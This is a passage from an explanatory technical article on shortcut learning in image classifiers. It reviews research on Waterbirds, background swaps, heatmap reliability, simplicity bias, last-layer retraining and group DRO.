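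CUB itself has label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses a corrected version that leaves out 252 images whose corrected labels are not among CUB's 200 classes. Confusing two similar species will rarely turn a landbird into a waterbird, so these errors probably matter less here. Some backgrounds are ambiguous too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* points out water scenes full of vegetation or sand, and land scenes with a lot of water.

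A model may also fail on a pasted bird because the picture looks artificial. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this problem for vision-language models that have not been trained on Waterbirds, though all the models it tested still did worse when bird and background did not match. The problem is less serious for a network that was trained on Waterbirds, which contains thousands of such pictures. But a good result on Waterbirds may not carry over to other tests. When *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared training methods across several benchmarks, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

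### Separating the background from the pasting

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a way to measure how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the pasting itself. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They then made seven altered versions: three remove the object and keep the background, one puts the object on plain black, and three put it on a background from another picture, taken from the same class, a random class, or always the next class on the list.

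The table gives the accuracy on some of these versions of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet labels and the other trained only on the nine broad classes, using a larger set of pictures from ImageNet. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Version | Trained on 1,000 labels | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
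| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, with the object covered by more background | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained on 1,000 labels lost 13.9 points of accuracy even when the new background came from the same class. Cutting and pasting must explain much of that loss. Randomising the background's class lowered accuracy by another 6.0 points, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to misleading backgrounds. Without the same-class version as a control, we would attribute the whole 19.9-point loss to misleading backgrounds.

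Randomising the background lowered accuracy by 6.0 to 13.6 points for the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 12.6 to 22.0 points for the five trained on the nine classes. This seems to support Gwern's argument that a shortcut is less useful to a network that has to tell a thousand categories apart. But in a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at the number of labels and the number of pictures, and found no evidence that either explained the difference.

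For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure is a worst case, since they tried many backgrounds with each object. The most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

A plain background removes the misleading scenery, but the image no longer looks like a photograph. *MaskTune* lists an accuracy of 85.6% for the baseline ResNet-50 on objects against black, ten points higher than on random backgrounds, so the wrong scenery did more harm than no scenery. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a newer study of objects in unusual settings, uses three kinds of plain background as controls: black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural photographs. If a network does equally well on all three, the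 choice of plain background is unlikely to explain its score.

### Changing one cue at a time

Replacing a whole background doesn't show whether the network had used the water, the horizon or the colour. A more specific test changes one cue and nothing else, as when researchers removed the source tag from a horse picture. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a classifier's reliance on a cue by adding it to pictures that lack it and that the classifier doesn't assign to the label in question. The score is the share of these pictures that switch to the label. In their experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a model relied on the cue, and a score below 0.1 meant it didn't.

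If swapping a cue often changes the classifier's answer, that is strong evidence that the classifier uses the cue, because nothing else has changed. If the answer rarely changes, that is much weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the cue. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted cues, with a weight of 3 for the animal, 2 for the ground and 2 for the trees. A cow on grass among oaks scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 in favour of "cow". If we swap the grass for sand, which goes with camels, the score is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, and the answer is still "cow". Swapping the oaks for palms instead also gives 3. The score drops to −1, and the answer changes to "camel", only when we swap both. Anyone who tested one background cue at a time and counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that the classifier used only the animal.

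Alavi found this blind spot in a real network trained to tell cats from dogs. The training pictures also contained eight artificial cues that usually agreed with the label, such as a patch in the corner, a colour tint and a border. Because so many cues agreed, reversing one of them rarely changed the network's answer. In three of five training runs, counting the changed answers detected none of the eight cues.

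Alavi instead measures how far the edit moves the score, whether or not the answer changes. In the cow example, the swap from grass to sand lowers the score from 7 to 3, which is easy to detect. This test found all eight cues. It requires access to the classifier's scores and a good control, since almost any edit will move the score a little. Alavi first compared the suspected shortcuts with small changes that should not matter, such as mirroring or cropping the picture. Later experiments showed that this control was too weak, because 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another, were wrongly flagged as shortcuts. When Alavi used placebo edits as the control instead, none of them were flagged, but Alavi made this correction after seeing the results. DeGrave and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with X-rays by swapping random patches as well as side markers.

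Both versions of the test work only if someone suspects the cue and can edit it. In the horse pictures, for example, someone had to notice the tag before anyone would think of removing it.

### Heatmaps and how to sort them

Heatmaps can suggest what to edit. The ones that exposed the horse tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's score for a label among the picture's pixels. In a neural network, LRP starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share of the score back to the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed.

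Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, with 6 coming from a unit that responds to horses' heads and 4 from a unit that responds to lettering. The method passes the 6 back towards the pixels of the head and the 4 towards the pixels of the lettering. The final pixel scores add up to 10. Lapuschkin and colleagues distinguish this method from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

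Looking through thousands of heatmaps one by one takes an expert a long time, so the same researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort them. The program computes a heatmap for every picture with a given label and usually shrinks the maps, which makes the sorting faster and less sensitive to small differences. It then links similar maps and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links to look for clusters with many links inside them and few between them. A large gap between consecutive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into clearly separate clusters. A person then looks at examples from each cluster and decides whether the classifier's strategy is reasonable.

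SpRAy's clusters showed what the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. The source tag accounted for two of the four clusters because it appeared in a different place in portrait images than in landscape ones.

SpRAy also exposed the neural network's aeroplane shortcut, the blue padding that the researchers had added at the edges of the pictures. The eigenvalues for the aeroplane pictures had large gaps between them, and in one cluster the heatmaps highlighted the padded edges. The researchers had missed this at first, probably because a single map that highlights a strip of blue looks like a response to the sky. A whole cluster of maps that highlight the border is harder to explain that way. Changing the padding confirmed the shortcut.

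SpRAy works best when a cue stays in one place, but many shortcuts move around from picture to picture or occur only rarely, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). The paper's method divides each picture into named parts, such as "sky" or "person", and adds up the heatmap for each part, so position no longer matters. This can work only if the program that names the parts has a name for the shortcut.

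Some cues, such as a colour cast or a background texture, cover the same pixels as everything else, so a pixel heatmap can't separate them from the objects. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends applying SpRAy to a deeper layer of the network for these cues, because different units there tend to respond to different concepts. A network can also use features that people can't see, for instance to tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Yet most people who use heatmaps assume they would recognise a shortcut if they saw it, according to Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Their method compares heatmaps statistically across a whole set of pictures, so it doesn't rely on anyone spotting the cue by eye.

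### When the heatmap misleads

A heatmap can also highlight something that the classifier never learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

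The networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same link between watermarks and dogs, and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The AUC of the networks trained on the second version did not fall when the researchers changed the link. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for the first networks than for the others.

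Clark and colleagues tested five heatmap methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, and found that how strongly the maps highlighted the watermark area hardly depended on which pictures the network had trained on. The training pictures explained at most 3% of the variation in highlighting, while whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted the watermark. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from the network.

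Clark and colleagues name the horse study as an example of a result that needs another look. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tag is still good, because the image edits don't depend on any heatmap. The two classifiers' heatmaps also differed on the same horse pictures. The tag's visibility can't explain that difference by itself, although the classifiers had different designs too. The aeroplane padding was mostly plain blue, with few edges for a heatmap to pick up. In the new experiment, the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's score, so their comparison doesn't show whether the watermark counted for or against the label.

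In a smaller test, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a marker to the training pictures of one class and checks whether the strongest point of each heatmap falls on it. On marked pictures, it did so 96% of the time with a simple saliency map and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of the network's inner layers. On clean pictures, the strongest point still fell where the marker would have been 56% of the time with the saliency map and 92% of the time with Grad-CAM. A heatmap may therefore reveal a shortcut even when the cue is absent, but a person would see only a bright spot over an unremarkable part of the picture. The textbook warns that the method works only for people who know to check.

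Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when people don't know in advance which shortcut a model uses. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. They did not test layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

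For each tagged picture, the researchers compared the heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images, and they regard anything above 0.75 as high. On the dog photographs, average similarity ranged across methods from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't, so the heatmaps were nearly useless for telling the two apart. The heatmaps worked better on the hand X-rays, where the averages were 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

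Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of such pictures do not reveal a model's reliance on the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disputes this. It uses a different way of comparing the explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and concludes that some methods may be able to reveal an unknown shortcut. The two results are compatible, since a measurable difference between two sets of heatmaps is of little help to a developer who has no clean model to compare with.

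Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw heatmaps and had no warning about shortcuts gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the model with a shortcut a median of 3, so they had some doubts about the shortcut model but did not reject it. People who saw heatmaps after a warning still gave the shortcut model a median of 3. Its median fell to 2 only among people who had a warning and also saw the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly the model's answer depends on a feature the tester chose in advance.

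The students in the husky experiment did much better, and nearly all of them mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations. Their task was easier because the explanations isolated the most influential parts of each picture, the shortcut was a large patch of snow, which everyone recognises, and the classifier's mistakes pointed to it.

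## Why the output follows the background when the network also encodes the object

A network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds mislabels many new pictures of waterbirds on land. It may lack an internal feature that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, which would leave it little to use except the background. Or it may have such a feature but give it too little weight. Researchers have found both problems. Correcting the weights takes minutes, while a missing feature means training the network again.

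### When the background is the better bet

Alavi's formula gave the ground a larger weight than the animal (2.94 against 2.20) because the ground is right in 95% of the training images and the animal in 90%. If the two cues err independently, then in 95 of every 1,000 training images the ground points to the right label and the animal to the wrong one, perhaps because the animal is blurred or far away. In another 45, the animal is right and the ground is wrong. A classifier that follows the ground in those 140 conflicts is right 68% of the time, compared with 32% for one that follows the animal. The gap between the two weights (2.944 − 2.197) is the logarithm of 95/45, about 0.75.

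Alavi proves that, with unlimited training images, no other weights give a lower average loss in this model. So a classifier that labels a cow on a beach as a camel is making the best available prediction by the standard used in training, though the developers had a different standard in mind.

The background's reliability explains only part of its influence. If only reliability mattered, an animal that matches the label in 99% of images, and whose weight is therefore 4.60, would easily outweigh the ground. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using images sampled from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's agreement with the label at 99% and varied how often the background agreed. As the background agreed more often, the networks became less accurate on images where bird and background conflicted, and their accuracy fell much further than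 that of a statistically optimal classifier.

### Why a perfect object cue can still lose

Suppose the animal and the ground both predict the right label in every training image. The formula gives both an infinite weight, so it no longer ranks them. Many combinations of weights label every image correctly, and which one the classifier learns depends on the training algorithm.

That algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, keeps adjusting the weights after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss still falls as the scores favour the correct labels more strongly. In a linear classifier, the weights then drift towards the max-margin solution. Apart from their overall scale, these are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label.

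In the next example, the animal cue is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground cue is twice as large, +2 for grass and −2 for sand, perhaps because the ground fills more of the picture. A cow on grass scores 1 in every row of the table.

| Weight on the animal | Weight on the ground | Sum of squares | Score for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.6 |

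The last row is the max-margin solution. It classifies the cow on a beach as a camel, even though the animal matched the label in every training image. A larger cue needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score, and the max-margin solution favors small weights. In Alavi's general version, each cue influences the score in proportion to the square of its size, so the ground counts four times as much as the animal here.

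If we add one picture of a cow on a beach to the training set, the weights must give that picture a score of at least 1 as well. The smallest weights that do so are 1 on the animal and 0 on the ground. With only two cues, one exception is therefore enough to rule out the background, as it was under the elimination rule.

Real networks have far more than two features, and some of these pick out individual training pictures. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated this with 1,000 training points. The core feature was almost free of noise, the shortcut was five times as large and matched the label 90% of the time, and many other features were pure noise. When there were enough noise features, the classifier used the shortcut for most points and fitted the exceptions with the noise. In effect, it memorised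 those exceptions, which didn't help it classify new ones. Something similar would explain how a network can get all 56 waterbirds on land right in training and still fail on others.

### Simple cues and large ones

The linear model receives the animal and the ground as numbers. A network has to build its features from pixels, and some are much easier to build than others. Researchers call the tendency to rely on the easier ones simplicity bias.

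Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a small picture of a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always had a 0 above a car, and the other always had a 1 above a truck. Four standard networks learned to tell the classes apart perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence changed.

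The networks could learn to classify the vehicles from the photographs. One of them, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% right when trained only on the photographs. But the digits allow 100% accuracy, so the networks might have used the digits instead simply because the digits were more reliable.

A further experiment with artificial data rules this out. Shah and colleagues combined one simple cue that was right 95% of the time with several complex cues that were always right. A rule based on the simple cue needed only one cutoff. A rule based on a complex cue needed six, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along a line. Small networks trained on the complex cues alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. When the simple cue was present too, they used only that one and reached about 95%, even after a search for better training settings. Adding the simple cue therefore lowered accuracy even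 when the test conditions matched those in training.

The max-margin argument doesn't explain this result because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a classifier that combined all the cues would have had a larger margin. The networks relied on the simple cue instead. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a simplified version of the data, that training puts nearly all the weight on the simple cue. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result and finds that models trained on Waterbirds depend on only a few directions in their input.

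Hermann and colleagues distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the more reliable cue. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks favour them. On Waterbirds, enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflict.

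In the same researchers' simulations, linear models showed little of this bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This seems to contradict the cow example, where a linear classifier followed the larger cue. The results probably differ because the cues in the simulations were sometimes wrong. In Alavi's model, the weights then adjust for a cue's size, and only its reliability matters. Size matters when the classifier can fit the training data perfectly, which a large network nearly always can.

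An object can mislead a network about as badly as a background can. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the label was the scenery and the bird was the shortcut. When bird and scenery matched in 95% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the reversed task and 73.8% on their version of the normal task. When they always matched, it was 36.1% on the reversed task and 38.4% on the normal one. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly names of objects, and this probably made birds unusually easy for them to extract.

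The amount of training data also affects which cue the network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which favors the rule with the shortest total length. That total is the length of the rule's description plus the length of the corrections for the labels it gets wrong. Suppose a rule based on the ground is right for 95% of the images and a rule based on the animal for 99%. The corrections then take about 0.29 bits per image for the ground rule and 0.08 for the animal rule. If the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes the shorter of the two after about 4,900 images.

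If the background always predicts the label correctly, a rule based on the animal does no better, however many images there are, just as a thousand more cows on grass did not narrow down the meaning of "cow". Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can sometimes do harm, because it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. In their tests on partly synthetic data, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

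### Refitting the last layer

None of this shows whether a network that follows the background also has a feature for the object. To find out, researchers look at its last layer. A ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, which are its features, and the last layer gives each of them a weight and adds up the results. This step works like the linear classifier above, except that the cues are features that the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues refit it as follows, a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

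1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest, so that the features can no longer change.
3. Take held-out images and make all groups the same size, by keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat this with ten different random draws and average the weights.
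5. Measure the accuracy of each group on the test set.

Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the new last layer relies less on the background, which usually predicts the correct label. The features had not changed, so they must already have contained enough information to tell the birds apart. A linear classifier fitted to frozen features is called a linear probe.

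Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks with their original last layers on images of birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
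| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training pictures for the network in the third row included no exceptions, so the elimination rule would leave three candidates. The network had learned to associate the label with both the bird and the background. In the worst group, it recognised 94.0% of the birds on grey, almost as many as a network trained only on such pictures. But it scored only 38.4% on whole pictures, because the background often determined the output when the bird and background indicated different labels. The researchers also found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the weighted sum is a fair description of this real network.

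The last row is a reason not to blame every error on the spurious correlation. That network could not have learned to link scenery with labels, but it had never learned to ignore scenery either, and it did about as badly on whole pictures as the network trained with a 95% match.

Some training methods prevent much of this reliance by giving more weight to the groups that do worst. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether such methods produce better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO, a leading method of this kind. After the researchers refitted the last layer of both networks, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Results on their other datasets were similar, so most of the advantage had been in the last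 layer.

Refitting with balanced groups requires someone to mark which images are exceptions. Holstege and colleagues achieved part of the improvement without this by whitening the features and then fitting a new last layer to the original training images, which still contained the spurious correlation. Whitening rescales and recombines the features so that they all vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated.

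Whitening the features helps because the max-margin solution favors cues that vary more. In the cow example, the ground varied twice as much as the animal, so it needed only half the weight to have the same effect, which added a quarter as much to the sum of squared weights that the solution minimizes. Whitening removes this advantage by giving all directions the same variance. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over the same procedure without whitening. Scaling each feature separately was worse than leaving the features unchanged, because they remained correlated.

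The images and the underlying features were the same in both cases, so the improvement is good evidence that the usual fitting procedure itself favours the background. But whitening helps only if the shortcut is among the features that vary most. On a text task where the shortcut was words such as "never", whitening made no significant difference. It can also amplify noise when there are about as many features as training images, so Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of how much the features vary along each direction.

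### When the feature is missing

Refitting the last layer can't help if the features don't encode the object. Alavi tested a pretrained network on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Alavi also tested a network trained from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Edited pictures" are training pictures in which the shortcuts no longer match the label, so only the animal predicts it.

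| Method | Birds, pretrained network | Cats and dogs, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| New last layer, fitted to edited pictures | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| New last layer, fitted to balanced groups (DFR) | 89.6% | 43.6% |
| Whole network retrained on edited pictures | 98.2% | 71.3% |

On the birds, a new last layer achieves almost as much as retraining the whole network, but it achieves little on the cats and dogs, where even balanced groups give only 43.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the whole network reached 71.3% there, so the animals were recognisable. Alavi concludes that the network trained from scratch never represented the animal.

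However, the two networks differ in more than pretraining. The cat and dog pictures are harder, and each of their four shortcuts agrees with the label 95% of the time. If the shortcuts err independently, a program that follows the majority of the four, and guesses when they are tied, will classify about 99.3% of the images correctly without using any feature of the animal. The actual network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images. Training changes a network only to reduce its errors, and with the shortcuts in use, hardly any errors remained for a feature of the animal to reduce.

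A network trained from scratch can learn the object if the shortcut gives the wrong class for more of the training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network this way on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The shortcut was a digit at the top, and the object was a second digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle below it. When the shortcut didn't match the object's class in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the object almost as accurately as a network trained on the objects alone. When the shortcut always matched, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but a new last layer could still identify digits and clothing well, though not vehicles.

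That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers also trained a network on the top digits only, with no clothing or vehicles, and then fitted a new last layer to the full pictures. It reached 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, about as good as the networks trained on the full pictures without exceptions. Training on the full pictures clearly helped only for the second digit, with 99% against 92.5%. Features for strokes and edges, learned from digits, were apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is in the features, but not that the network learned it as a feature of the object.

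To learn the word "cow", a learner must be able to tell cows from other things and must attach the word to that distinction rather than to the grass. The cow example did not separate these two requirements. The pretrained bird network could already make the right distinction, and its error was mostly in how it attached the label, so a small set of balanced pictures was enough to correct it. The cat and dog network had no usable distinction between the animals, so better examples could help only if they also changed its features.

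Some networks fall between these two cases, because one feature can respond to both the object and the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign pictures, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. After refitting, the last layer did not use features that responded only to the patch. It kept some that responded only to the lesion, and others that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the weight of such a mixed feature can't separate its response to the lesion from its response to the patch. However, this evidence comes from heatmaps of individual features, which may be misleading for the reasons Clark and colleagues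 found.

The accuracy figures from the skin experiment are also hard to interpret. On lesions without a patch, refitting raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% for malignant ones but lowered it from 94.3% to 77.7% for benign ones. This looks partly like a general shift towards the answer "malignant", which we would expect anyway, because the original training set had more than seven benign pictures for every malignant one. When the researchers pasted patches onto malignant lesions, the original network did no worse (65.0%), so the patch can't have caused most of its mistakes.

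Kirichenko and colleagues found a clearer limit to retraining only the last layer when they tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture. They tested it on pictures in which shape and texture point to different labels, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The original network based 21.4% of its decisions on shape. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The original features contained some information about shape, but far less than a network can learn.

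Pretraining therefore has a large effect on how much a new last layer can achieve. With a newer network, ConvNeXt, and a better choice of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds using only ordinary training and a refitted last layer. But pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares Waterbirds networks with and without ImageNet pretraining. Adding a small yellow square raised the probability of "landbird" by 12% in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it in the pretrained ones. Adding a human face to the background raised that probability by up to 4% in the pretrained networks but had no significant effect on the others.

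## Training on images that break the correlation

The Waterbirds training set already contains exceptions to the correlation, but a model trained in the ordinary way can label all of them correctly and still do badly on new exceptions. The methods below make the same training exceptions count for more. All but a few require someone to have marked which images are exceptions.

### Learning the exceptions by heart

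A large network can classify an exception correctly by memorising the image instead of recognising the bird. The classifier in Holstege and colleagues' simulation used random noise to do this. A real network could use a detail found in only one picture, such as the outline of a branch.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains the preference for memorising by counting the images that each rule gets wrong. In the cow example, the ground indicates the right label in 950 of every 1,000 training images and the animal in 900. A network that follows the ground therefore has 50 images left to memorise, compared with 100 for one that follows the animal. To memorise an image, the network must put extra weight on details that help with no other image. Training tends towards small weights, so it favours following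 the ground.

Their proof of this covers an extreme case, in which at most about one image in 2,000 is an exception, but an experiment on Waterbirds supports the same conclusion. They fitted classifiers of many sizes to the features of a pretrained network, giving all four groups equal weight. A small classifier, which couldn't fit all the training images, classified 73.4% of the worst group correctly on the test set. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher.

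In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear classifier trained on data like those in Holstege and colleagues' simulation will memorise the exceptions if the images contain enough random details, and will then label nearly every new image by the shortcut. Without the random details, the classifier learns the shortcut first and then shifts to the core feature, because only that feature lets it label the exceptions correctly. Bayat and colleagues compare keeping the shortcut and memorising the exceptions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles (orbits within orbits) for the planets that didn't fit.

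There is some direct evidence that real networks memorise training images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Switching off the one to three channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern) with the most influence on each group's loss shifted accuracy on the training images by up to 12 percentage points in the two rare groups but by no more than 2.2 in the common ones. Accuracy on new images from the rare groups stayed fairly stable, as we would expect if the channels had stored particular training images.

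However, this network had labelled only 48% of the landbirds on water correctly in training, so it hadn't memorised most of them. It was probably close to undecided on many of those images, so almost any disturbance would change its answer, and the 12-point shift amounts to only about 22 images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for photographs of faces, where fewer neurons had to be switched off to change the network's answer for images from the rare group.

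### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training has little reason to prefer a better rule for the rare groups, because they barely affect the average. If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses on landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, ordinary training minimises roughly

0.73 L₁ + 0.04 L₂ + 0.01 L₃ + 0.22 L₄.

Suppose the four losses are 0.05, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.1. Reducing the loss on landbirds on land from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the average by 0.022, while reducing the loss on waterbirds on land from 1.2 to 0 lowers it by only 0.012.

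Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, minimises the largest of the four losses instead:

max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

In the example, only the loss of 1.2 for waterbirds on land counts at first. Once it has fallen to 0.9, the loss for landbirds on water counts as well. The name comes from a guarantee about changes in the mix of groups. The average loss on any mixture of the four groups is no higher than the loss on the worst group, so a low maximum means a low average loss however common each combination of bird and background is.

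An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm gives each of the four groups a weight. At each step, it computes the loss on an image, multiplies the weight of that image's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales the four weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that image, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight. With η = 0.1, a loss of 1.2 raises a group's weight by about 13% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.05 raises it by 0.5%. A group that the network classifies poorly therefore gains weight until its loss falls. In practice, the algorithm processes images in batches, and a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

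### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on Waterbirds in three settings. The standard setting was 300 passes through the training images. The second penalised large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual, and the third stopped after a single pass. The penalty and the early stop are both forms of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

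| Setting | Ordinary training, training images | Ordinary training, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

In the standard setting, both methods fit every training image, so all four losses, including the largest, are close to zero. A network that has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land therefore meets group DRO's objective as well as one that can recognise waterbirds.

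This argument doesn't explain why group DRO still scored 16.9 points higher than ordinary training on the test images. The difference may come from early in training, before the losses vanished. There was no such difference on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Both methods scored 41.1% on its worst group.

A strong regularisation penalty limits how much the network can memorise, so it gets some training images wrong, and the objective determines which ones. Ordinary training minimises average error, which the rare group barely affects, and accuracy on that group falls to 35.7% even on the training images. Group DRO keeps that figure at 97.5%, and most of this accuracy carries over to new images because the network has memorised less. Regularisation alone therefore makes the problem worse, because without it ordinary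 training also fits the exceptions, apparently by using the birds in some of them.

(With early stopping, group DRO did better on test images than on training images. This is probably because the training figure covers the whole of the single pass, while the network was still improving.)

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight than its loss alone would. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy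 from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Balancing the groups

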